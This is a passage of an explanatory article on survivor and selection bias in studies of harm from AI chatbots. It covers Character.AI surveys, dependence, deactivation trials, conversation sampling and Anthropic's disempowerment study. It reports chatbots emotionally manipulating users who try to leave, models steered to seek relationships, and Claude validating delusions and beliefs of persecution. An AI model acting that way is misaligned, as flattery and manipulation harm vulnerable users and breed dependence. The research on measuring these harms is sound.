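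A company can check for depletion by comparing successive groups of newcomers at the same stage. If people who joined in January and people who joined in July both have a first-month harm rate of 1.9%, an update released between those dates probably did not make the product safer for new users. This comparison works only if the two groups started with a similar mix of people, and early adopters may differ from those who join later. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns that the size and direction of such biases are hard to predict, so the pattern in this example may not apply to other products.

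### The Character.AI cohort

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and invited them back about a year later. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a platform that pays people to complete surveys. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots, and about half had used it for over a year. The sample therefore left out anyone who had tried the site and quit within weeks.

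Other studies of heavy or established users have the same gap. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 active Character.AI users, about half of them long-term. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) enrolled "power users" only after they ranked among the day's top 1,000 senders of voice messages, then followed them. It acknowledges that selecting users this way may bias the behaviour it observed.

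Only 439 people (37.1%) completed Zhang's second survey. The researchers could not contact 59.54% of the original participants, or about 704 of the 743 people lost, because they were no longer active on Prolific. People can leave Prolific and keep using Character.AI, so this dropout is weak evidence of how many people quit the chatbot.

Of the 439 who returned, 108 (25%) had stopped using either Character.AI or chatbots in general; the paper says one in one place and the other elsewhere. The main analysis set their chatbot use at follow-up to zero, which would be wrong for anyone who had switched to another chatbot.

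Heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers measured intensity of use with a scale that combines time spent, the number of chatbots a person confides in and how much the person would miss them. A user one standard deviation above average on this scale had 37% lower odds of returning, and a user one standard deviation above average in well-being had 27% lower odds. Men also returned less often, while single people and those who had completed more Prolific tasks returned more often.

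Heavier users were less likely to return for the follow-up survey, but among those who did return, each additional standard deviation in intensity of use at baseline was associated with nearly double the odds of still using the chatbot (odds ratio 1.95). Heavy users can therefore be over-represented in a usage log and under-represented in a follow-up survey of the same people.

Losing heavy users and losing contented users can push an estimate of the share of unhappy users in opposite directions. Suppose 40% of 1,000 heavy users and 20% of 1,000 light users are unhappy, which makes the true share 30%. If 30% of heavy users and 50% of light users return, regardless of whether they are unhappy, the survey will find that 27.5% are unhappy. If instead 45% of unhappy users and 35% of the others return, regardless of how much they use the chatbot, it will find 35.5%. Both kinds of loss occurred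 in Zhang's study, so the net error could go either way.

Life satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, and the sense of belonging averaged 4.50 and then 3.82. The first averages cover all 1,182 people, but the second cover only the 439 who returned, who were less happy to begin with. The lower averages therefore don't by themselves show that people became less happy over the year.

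Zhang and colleagues estimated the link between chatbot use and well-being with models that adjust for each person's well-being at the start. One standard deviation more intense use at follow-up went with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower. The figure was 0.06 for companionship, as judged from people's own descriptions of their relationship with chatbots, and 0.07 for disclosing personal matters, though the last narrowly missed statistical significance. Intensity at the start had no clear direct link with later well-being. The association was only indirect, in that people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, when heavier use went with lower well-being.

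More intensive users also spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. Once the models included time with others, the remaining link between intensity of use and well-being was no longer statistically significant.

These associations are small. *The Rise of AI Companions*, from the same research group, set 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest. The link with intensity was somewhat stronger, at 0.12, among the 331 people who still used chatbots. The second survey measured use and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may also have led people to use chatbots more. When the researchers replaced follow-up use with simulated values closer to baseline use, the association weakened but stayed negative.

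The study does not test whether harm causes people to stop using chatbots. Its model of who continued using them did not include baseline well-being, so it cannot show whether unhappier users were more likely to quit.

### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout with a method devised by the economist James Heckman. The method is meant for cases where an unmeasured factor affects both whether a person responds and the outcome. Ordinary adjustment cannot remove the resulting bias, because it assumes that respondents resemble non-respondents with the same measured characteristics.

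The method uses two equations. The first predicts whether each person will return, from characteristics known at baseline. It gives everyone a score, k, which corresponds to a probability of returning. The second predicts the outcome, with an added term for selection:

expected outcome among those who return = usual prediction + c × λ

λ = φ(k) / Φ(k)

Here φ(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k, and Φ(k) is the area under the curve to the left of k, which equals the probability of returning. The ratio λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance. A person who returns despite a low chance of doing so probably had a strong unmeasured reason, and λ estimates how strong. If such reasons are related to the outcome, the coefficient c will differ from zero, and including the term removes the bias.

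This depends on two assumptions. The unmeasured influences on returning and on the outcome must follow a joint normal distribution, which is hard to check because the outcomes of non-respondents are missing. There should also be a variable that affects whether people return but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Without one, as *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization* explains, λ can overlap so closely with the other predictors that their effects are hard to separate.

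An HIV survey in South Africa had a good candidate for such a variable, the identity of the interviewer. Only 35% of the women contacted agreed to a test, and people who suspected they had HIV might have been more likely to refuse. Some interviewers were much more persuasive than others, but the survey assigned them by area, so an interviewer's identity should not predict who had HIV. McGovern, Marra and colleagues (2015) used this variable in *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation*. The correction raised estimated prevalence among women from 24% to 33% and widened the 95% confidence interval from 23–26% to 27–40%. Among men the estimate rose from 16% to 25%, but the interval (15–35%) included the original estimate, so there may have been no bias. McGovern's team got similar results with distributions other than the normal one.

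*Heckman-type selection models to obtain unbiased estimates with missing measures outcome* (Koné, Bonfoh and colleagues, 2019) tested the Heckman method on simulated births. In the simulation, a supplement for pregnant women adds 50 grams to a baby's weight, and women with more health knowledge have heavier babies and are more likely to give birth where staff can weigh them. Ordinary regression on the recorded weights greatly underestimated the supplement's effect, and filling in missing weights by multiple imputation barely helped. The Heckman estimates were correct on average but varied more. However, the simulation was designed to meet the method's assumptions.

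In the team's real data, from Côte d'Ivoire, the correction raised the estimated effect on birth weight from 22 to 53 grams. Distance to a clinic was meant to affect only whether a baby was weighed, but it no longer predicted this once the model included the mother's village and other characteristics. The correction must therefore have relied on other variables, such as anaemia, which might affect birth weight directly.

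In the Character.AI study, the best candidate for a variable that predicts who returns but doesn't affect well-being is the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific. It strongly predicted who returned, and it was left out of the equations for well-being. But people who complete many online surveys may spend more time alone at home, which could affect their well-being. The results give some reason for concern, because people with a low predicted chance of returning spent more time with others in person at follow-up. Selection could explain this, but so could a direct link between doing many surveys and seeing few people.

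In the equations for well-being, the coefficient on λ was close to zero, so there was no sign of bias from unmeasured causes of dropout. This result is reassuring only if the model's assumptions hold, and Zhang and colleagues say the correction cannot eliminate such bias. Randomly varying the payment for the second survey would have given the correction a better variable, but everyone who completed it received $10. The correction also doesn't account for people who left Character.AI before the study began, since it models only the dropout between the two surveys.

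### When the product learns from those who stay

Companies also use data from current users to train their systems, so the loss of some users can affect how well a product works for those who remain. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this as a feedback loop. For each group of users:

users next round = users this round × share who stay + new users

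The share of a group's users who stay falls as the system's errors for that group rise. After each round, the company retrains the system to minimize its average error across current users. A group that has shrunk counts for less in that average, so the system may make more errors for that group, causing more of its members to leave.

Suppose a system must choose one number to serve everyone. Group A wants +1, group B wants −1, and each person's error is the squared distance between the chosen number and the one they want. If the groups are the same size, the best choice is 0 and everyone has an error of 1. If group A grows to 60% of users, the best choice moves to 0.2, and the errors become 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B. If the share of each group that stays is e^(−error), 53% of group A stays but only 24% of group B. The next retraining is then likely to move the choice further towards what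 A wants.

The process can start from a fair position. In one of Hashimoto's simulations, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. Because of chance differences, the system had almost no data from one of the groups after 500 rounds.

The team also tested text autocomplete systems by having 1,000 participants reproduce tweets written in either African-American or Standard-American English. They compared ordinary training with a method that gives more weight to cases where the system makes large errors. For the African-American English tweets, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Participants only said whether they would continue, and the later rounds were simulated, so the researchers did not observe anyone leaving. The method also needs some data from every group, so it cannot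 help people who have disappeared from the data altogether.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extended the model and showed that common fairness rules can make one group's users leave faster. To keep the groups in balance, a company has to know what makes people leave and equalize it across groups.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) and *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulated platforms where users leave if they receive no recommendation and each one who leaves is immediately replaced by a new user. The population can settle into a stable mix with one group reduced to a small fraction. The total number of users never changes, so a company that watched only that number would not notice the group's decline.

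Other recent work is more theoretical. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study systems that receive outcome data only for the people they accept. A lender, for example, never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. They show that retraining on those outcomes alone can undermine the mathematical guarantee that the system will stabilize. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how much an app's existing users can reveal about new users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite.

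A similar feedback loop could affect safety training. If harmed users leave, a company that adjusts its safeguards using recent conversations will fit them to the people who needed them least. Hashimoto's model assumes that worse service always makes people more likely to leave. If a harm instead made people use the product more, the training data would increasingly come from harmed users.

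## Users who stay because they depend on the system

Some harms make people use a product more, and dependence is the clearest example. A person is dependent on an AI system when they find it hard to reduce their reliance on it and that reliance makes them less able to function without it. People harmed in this way tend to stay, so they make up a larger share of current users than of everyone who started using it.

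### What counts as dependence

People can use a system often without depending on it. Someone may ask a chatbot thirty questions a day and happily go without it on holiday. Useful reliance can be hard to give up because the person would lose something valuable, but it doesn't make them less capable than they would have been without the system.

Attachment is an emotional bond. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) identifies it by four signs: people stay close to the chatbot, feel distress when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to act independently elsewhere. De Freitas argues that attachment can be beneficial and that only some forms are dysfunctional. Loss of skill is also distinct from dependence. A person whose French lapses after years of using AI translation has lost a skill, but is not dependent on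 the translator if they could give it up without much trouble.

Judging whether a system "impairs functioning" requires comparing how the person copes without it now with how they would have coped if they had never used it. Three cases show why this is the right baseline.

A blind person uses an AI system all day to describe letters, food labels and street signs. Losing it would make life much harder, but no harder than before they started using it, so this is useful reliance. It might not be if the person had given up other help, such as a human reading service, and could not get it back.

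It is harder to tell whether a programmer who refuses to work without AI depends on it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. One programmer reported that their coding skills had begun to atrophy as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. They also described pressure to work faster, which made unaided work a poor use of time. Refusing to work without AI may therefore be a sensible decision. The programmer is dependent only if they would struggle to cut back and now work worse unaided than they once did.

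A lonely user meets the first condition for dependence if they try to stop talking to a chatbot and cannot. They meet the second if they can no longer sleep or calm down without it, though they once could. If their evenings are only duller without it, habit or attachment is a better description.

Questionnaires do not distinguish these cases well. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, 74 people considered themselves dependent on chatbots, yet on average they disagreed with the statements in published dependence scales. They used chatbots several times a day, while the other respondents used them several times a week, but session length did not distinguish the two groups. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) warns that people who use chatbots heavily to save time may get similar scores for "problematic use" to those who use them to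 cope with loneliness.

A more basic limitation of usage logs is that they record only the time people spend with the system, while both conditions concern what happens when someone tries to go without it. Interruptions to a service provide some evidence of this. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts written after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play and after OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5. Users who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health afterwards. This is evidence of distress at separation, but it is not enough to establish dependence.

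### How dependence reverses survivor bias

Suppose 10,000 people start using a companion chatbot in the same month, and 10% of them quickly become dependent. Dependent users leave at a rate of 2% a month and the rest at 10%:

| Months since joining | Dependent users | Other users | Share dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 941 | 6,561 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 886 | 4,783 | 15.6% |
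| 12 | 785 | 2,542 | 23.6% |
| 24 | 616 | 718 | 46.2% |

After a year, about 24% of the cohort's remaining users are dependent. This figure correctly measures how many remaining users may need help, but it is a poor estimate of how likely a newcomer is to become dependent. The visibility ratio is 78.5% divided by 28.2%, or 2.8, and it grows every month, so a company could not correct the estimate by dividing by a constant.

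If 10,000 people with the same mix joined every month, 14% of all users would be dependent after a year, and the share would eventually level off at about 36%. The company would see dependence rise for years even though newcomers' risk never changed. Similar sorting makes a product seem to get safer when harmed users leave. A company that combined breakdowns and dependence in a single index of harm might see no trend.

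Comparisons of long and short use can also mislead. In the example, 24% of those who stayed for a year are dependent, compared with 3% of those who left during it. Long use appears to multiply the risk by seven, but the later months added no risk. Everyone who became dependent did so at the start, and dependent users were more likely to stay. The bias had the opposite effect in the earlier example of a harmless job, where long exposure looked protective because frail workers left.

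The evidence that dependence keeps people in the data is mostly indirect. In the Character.AI cohort, Zhang and colleagues found that more intensive users were more likely to be using chatbots a year later, but people can use a chatbot intensively without depending on it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* links very heavy use to self-reported signs of emotional dependence but doesn't show which came first.

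*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gives better evidence on how the desire to continue can outlast enjoyment. The researchers altered the internal activity of a language model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the same period, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and did so faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

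Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the chatbot less over time but felt sadder at parting from it. Random variation could put some people in that category, so the difference between users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions is more informative. About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead. The figure was one in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics rather than politics. Participants followed a set schedule, so the trial could not show who would have kept using the chatbot by choice, although those with relationship-seeking versions expressed more interest in future AI companionship.

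### Why the harm can stay hidden

Harm to dependent users can go unnoticed even when the data include many of them. Companies often treat retention as a measure of success. In the example, 33% of the cohort remains after a year. If a redesign doubled the share of newcomers who became dependent, 38% would remain, and the redesign would look like an improvement.

Companion apps also have a financial reason to make leaving difficult, because they typically earn money from engagement. De Freitas describes an audit of five major platforms in which all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to end a conversation. One chatbot told the user that it existed only for them. Such tactics significantly increased engagement in a general-population sample. They may work partly by making users feel responsible for the chatbot, so users could find it hard to leave even after the chatbot no longer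 comforted them.

Satisfaction scores do little to reveal dependence, since someone can value each conversation and still be unable to cut back. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests may help it build a chatbot that discourages dependence, but finding out how many users become dependent requires following them after release.

Researchers also need to compare users with people who have not used AI. As AI becomes an ordinary part of work and study, non-users become fewer and less typical. If everyone's ability to write unaided fell by the same amount, comparing heavy users with light users would not reveal the decline, just as comparing workers in a factory would not reveal harm from air they all breathe. Zhao and colleagues expect trials with new users to become increasingly difficult as the number of non-users shrinks, and propose paying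 existing users to stop instead.

### People who start because they are already in need

Selection also occurs when people start using a product. Companion chatbots may attract people who are already lonely or distressed, which would make the chatbots look more harmful than they are when users are compared with non-users. This is the opposite of the healthy hire effect.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later increased their use of social chatbots, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, greater chatbot use did predict greater loneliness. These exploratory results support selection by need but leave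 open how much harm follows.

Selection alone could make users of a companion chatbot about twice as likely as non-users to be lonely. Suppose 20% of 100,000 adults are lonely, and 10% of the lonely adults but only 4% of the others start using the chatbot. Of the 5,200 users, 2,000 (38%) would be lonely before the chatbot had any effect, compared with 19% of non-users.

If the chatbot then relieved the loneliness of a quarter of its lonely users, 29% of users would still be lonely, and a comparison with non-users would make a helpful product look harmful. This is confounding, which can also make a harmful workplace look safe, as when conditions at a factory kill some of its workers but their death rate is still lower than that of the country as a whole.

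Comparing users with one another solves only part of the problem, because need can also determine how much people use the product. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Their lower well-being could be a result of seeking that support or a reason for it.

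Tracking users from the day they join can introduce the opposite error, making the chatbot look more helpful than it is. People may start using it when they are loneliest, such as just after a move or a break-up, and many would have recovered without it.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

Reluctance to give up AI has already disrupted one experiment, as METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in February. Its first study, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second study with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first.

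Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The data cover more than 800 tasks. Recruitment had become harder because more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

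Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but calls its data only very weak evidence of its size.

Random assignment could not solve this problem, because developers had already chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 80% on the other five, for an average saving of 45%. If the developer withholds four of the 80% tasks, the average saving on the remaining six is 22%. An experiment on those six could estimate their average accurately and still understate the average for all ten by about half.

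Lower pay may explain some of the reluctance, since the first study paid $150 an hour and the second paid $50. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it did not randomize pay, so the study cannot separate the two causes.

The study measured a benefit and did not test for dependence, but the same mechanism would affect a study of harm. People decide whether to take part by considering what they would lose without AI, and for dependent people that loss is part of the harm. A study that asks people to go without AI will therefore tend to miss those who would struggle most. METR is considering assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would reduce selection bias among tasks but worsen it among developers, since taking part could mean giving up AI entirely.

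### Paying users to stop

The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues faced the same difficulty. In it, ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. The Stanford-led team screened 7,900 people in the United States on Prolific. Participants had to be established daily users who were willing to stop for $40 a week, with Chrome as their main browser and ChatGPT as their main assistant. The team invited 1,250 people to a preliminary survey, and 625 entered the trial.

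A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages sent from each participant's ChatGPT account on any device. In the fourteen-day group, 263 of 306 participants (85.9%) completed the survey at the end of the trial, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the one-day group. The bonus for keeping to the rules may explain the difference, because it was $80 for fourteen days and $5.71 for one day. The main analysis assumes that people who dropped out resembled those with similar recorded answers who stayed. A second analysis, which gave extra weight to people who resembled the dropouts, produced similar results.

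The fourteen-day group had a relative fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations and reported more in-person interactions and more social support. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state, broader well-being or time spent working. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

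Members of the fourteen-day group also reported using AI less at the follow-up, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in number of messages or time spent. People's reports of how much they have cut back may therefore be unreliable, which matters for any measure of dependence that relies on self-report.

Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but daily time spent using ChatGPT made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over time. Another explanation is selection, because long-standing users are the ones who did not leave, and they may always have been more likely to let AI replace contact with other people. Early adopters may also differ from later ones. The trial randomly assigned who stopped using AI, but not how long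 people had used it beforehand.

The entry conditions excluded people who wanted more than $40 a week to stop using AI, and including them could have changed the result in either direction. Suppose they make up 20% of established users, and giving up AI lowers loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations among everyone else. If it lowers theirs by 0.40, the average reduction across all established users is 0.16. If they rely on a chatbot for company and giving it up raises their loneliness by 0.30, the average reduction is 0.02.

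A high price does not prove dependence, because the blind user and the busy programmer might both ask for more than $40. People who accept the offer may also still depend on the system. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group complied fully, compared with 92% of the one-day group. Some of those who did not may have found it hard to stop, or they may have had a deadline.

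### Assigning people to use a chatbot

Researchers can also assign people to start using a system. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot used text or voice and what kind of conversations participants had. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

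The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. Because they chose how much to use it, the experiment can't show whether heavier use harmed them or people who were already struggling used the chatbot more.

A companion paper on the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, associated voice models with better well-being after adjusting for how long people used them. This carries the same risk as adjusting for employment status in a factory study, because both the type of chatbot and the user's state of mind can affect how long someone uses it. Comparing people with equal use can therefore create a spurious link between voice and well-being that random assignment had ruled out.

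Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show how they would have fared without a chatbot. It also left out anyone unwilling to use one for a month. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included a comparison without AI in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships.

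Trials that assign people to start using a chatbot can include people who would never have sought one out, which reduces selection by need. However, those people may be less likely to become dependent than people who choose a chatbot because they are lonely. Three or four weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop. Deactivation trials recruit people who have used AI for months or years, but they measure the effect of stopping, which need not be the reverse of the effect of starting. If long use has weakened someone's friendships or skills, two weeks without AI may not restore them.

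## Which conversations and outcomes are sampled

Trials that assign people to start or stop using a chatbot usually follow a few hundred people. Figures for millions of users come from stored conversations, which a provider filters several times before publishing a rate.

### From stored conversations to a published rate

People or their conversations can drop out of a monitoring study at every step. The provider first decides which traffic the study may include, then chooses a time window and a unit to sample, such as a message, a conversation or a user. Because running a capable model on every conversation is expensive, a cheap screening classifier often discards those that look irrelevant, and a better classifier grades the rest by severity. The published rate is the number of cases above some level of severity, divided by the total number of items in the sample.

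The system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude leaves out business customers. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe how it has AI models summarise and group conversations so that staff do not have to read them. The analysis excludes Team and Enterprise accounts, companies that connect to Claude through its programming interface (API), and customers whose contracts bar Anthropic from keeping their data. The exclusions still applied in a 2026 pilot for outside researchers, in which Anthropic drew about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for teams at Stanford and Oxford, all from its Free, Pro and Max plans. Someone who talks to Claude through another company's companion app would be missing, because that company is an API customer.

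Deleted chats are also missing. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. If people tend to delete conversations they regret, the log will contain too few of them. For most API traffic, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a 30-day limit whether or not anyone asks for deletion. Anthropic can keep a chat for two years if its systems flag it as breaking the rules, and it keeps rated conversations for five years, so older records can contain too many of both.

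Anthropic's usage studies may include chats from users who refuse to let the company train models on them, because that setting covers training and the company separately reserves the right to de-identify data for research. In the 2026 pilot, however, a sample of conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, included only consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. People who agree may differ from people who refuse, so two studies of the same company's products can leave out different kinds of users.

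OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* draws on 1.5 million conversations but is limited to consumer use. Slashdot reports that the study did not count users under 18, a group whose exposure to harm worries many regulators and parents.

The time window excludes anyone who is inactive during it. A user who opens the product one week in four has a one-in-four chance of appearing in a one-week sample. If samples are taken weekly, someone who used the product every week for two years had about 104 chances to appear, while someone who quit after a month had four or five.

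Privacy protections can hide rare harms too. Clio discards any group of similar conversations that comes from too few accounts. A classifier built to detect a known kind of harm can still count those conversations, but an analyst reading Clio's summaries would not discover a new kind that had affected only a few people.

### Heavy users and the unit of analysis

Length-biased sampling is sampling in which people with longer or heavier use are more likely to be picked. Choosing conversations at random has this effect, because someone who holds twenty times as many conversations is twenty times as likely to supply any one of them. For any group of users:

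group's share of conversations = group's share of users × conversations per user in the group / conversations per user overall

If 50 of 1,000 users hold 100 conversations a week each and the other 950 hold 5 each, the weekly total is 9,750 conversations. The 50 heavy users are 5% of users but hold 5,000 of those conversations, so they would supply about 51% of a random sample of conversations.

Suppose a system has 1,000 users, and 50 of them are heavy users who each have 100 conversations a week. If 1% of the heavy users' conversations are harmful and none of the others' are, there will be 50 harmful conversations, or 0.51% of the total. The number of people affected depends on how those conversations are distributed among the heavy users. If each conversation has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a heavy user has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of at least one in the week, so about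 32 people would be affected, or 3.2% of all users. If one person had all 50 harmful conversations, 0.1% of users would be affected, and if each heavy user had exactly one, 5% would be. The rate per conversation is 0.51% in all three cases.

Each unit answers a different question:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all conversations | 0.51% | How often does the system take part in a harmful conversation? |
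| Harmful share of each user's conversations, averaged over users | 0.05% | How risky is one conversation for a typical user? |
| Share of users with at least one harmful conversation | 3.2% | How many people may need help this week? |
| Share of heavy users with at least one | 63% | What risk does a heavy user face in a week? |

A provider cannot accurately estimate the share of users affected by harm if it samples conversations and then groups them by account. If it sampled one conversation in ten, it would see about 439 of the 1,000 users, but it would catch a harmful conversation from only about 5 of them. It would estimate that 1.1% of users were affected, about a third of the true share, because the sample would miss most harmful conversations.

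To find out how many people are affected, the provider has to sample users and then check all of their conversations. Giving less weight to conversations from heavy users does not produce this number. If the provider divides each conversation's weight by the number of conversations its user held, every user counts equally, but the result is the 0.05% in the second row.

### Anthropic's disempowerment study

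In a study released in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations to look for disempowerment, which they define as holding false beliefs about reality, making value judgments that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so the team mainly measured whether a conversation could cause these outcomes. For example, they would class a conversation as severe for beliefs about reality if Claude confirmed a user's delusion.

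A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened the random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 and passed 110,233, or 7.4%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each conversation that passed as none, mild, moderate or severe. The published rate of severe reality distortion potential, 0.076% of the whole sample, corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those that passed the screen.

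Severe potential for distorted value judgments or distorted actions was less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. In about one in 300 conversations, there were signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

The overall rate depends heavily on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. If programmers moved to an app that the study did not cover, the overall rate would rise even if Claude treated everyone the same way as before.

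The researchers ran both models on 5,000 user-rated conversations and estimated that screening missed about 12% of the relevant ones. If the screen missed the same share of severe reality distortion cases in ordinary traffic, the corrected rate would be about 0.086%. This check used Opus's grades as the standard, so it could not detect cases that both models missed. The screen also removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower such users.

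Errors in grading could matter more than losses in screening. On a test set of 50 conversations, Opus gave the same grade as a human labeller 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Errors of one level can have a large effect on the count of severe cases because milder cases are far more numerous. The team analysed about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, more than six times the number that were severe. If 6,000 conversations were truly moderate and 1,000 truly severe, and the classifier put a tenth of each group in the other category, it would label 1,500 conversations severe, 50% more than the true number.

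The study examined each transcript separately, so it cannot show how many people the 1,140 conversations came from. It also counts each conversation once, regardless of length. This includes one group of severe cases in which Claude validated users' beliefs that they were victims of surveillance or persecution across 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Sharma's team estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, but this is not an estimate of how many people would be involved.

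Some conversations contained evidence that the harm had already happened. In 0.048%, a user had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it, or had otherwise acted against their own values. The team found no cases of distorted value judgments. They regard these figures as a likely lower bound, partly because users may never return to express regret and may not know that a belief they have adopted is false. Most users with distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

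The argument that 0.048% is a lower bound is persuasive about missed cases, but it assumes that false alarms are rare. That rate comes to about 720 conversations, a tenth of the 7,200 with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of those 7,200, half of the 720 would be false alarms. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to test the classifier on, although they argue that if it were prone to false alarms, it would have produced many obvious ones.

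### Conversations that users chose to rate

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time but keeps user-rated ones for longer, so researchers used rated conversations to study change over a year. They classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

Rated conversations seem to be about three times as likely as ordinary ones to touch on the subjects of the study. The screen passed 21.6% of the 5,000 rated conversations in the screening test, compared with 7.4% of the random December sample, although the two samples may come from different periods.

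Among rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, so the releases alone probably do not explain it. People also rated more conversations on high-risk subjects such as relationships. This cannot fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

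A change in who gives ratings could produce the same trend. Suppose that in one month users rate 2,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are complaints about basic failures such as broken code and 100 (5%) have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the number of complaints, users will rate only 1,500 conversations, and the same 100 will make up 6.7% of them. Sharma and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause. Other possible causes are that vulnerable users became more likely to give ratings, or that users in general became more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

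It would help to know whether the same people gave ratings throughout the year, but according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company unlinks feedback from user IDs before using it. A provider could avoid this problem in future by running the same classifier on a random sample of traffic every month and keeping the counts after deleting the transcripts.

Users gave potentially disempowering conversations above-average approval for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was still above average when users had apparently adopted a distorted belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own. This fits the explanation that people cannot complain about a harm they have not noticed.

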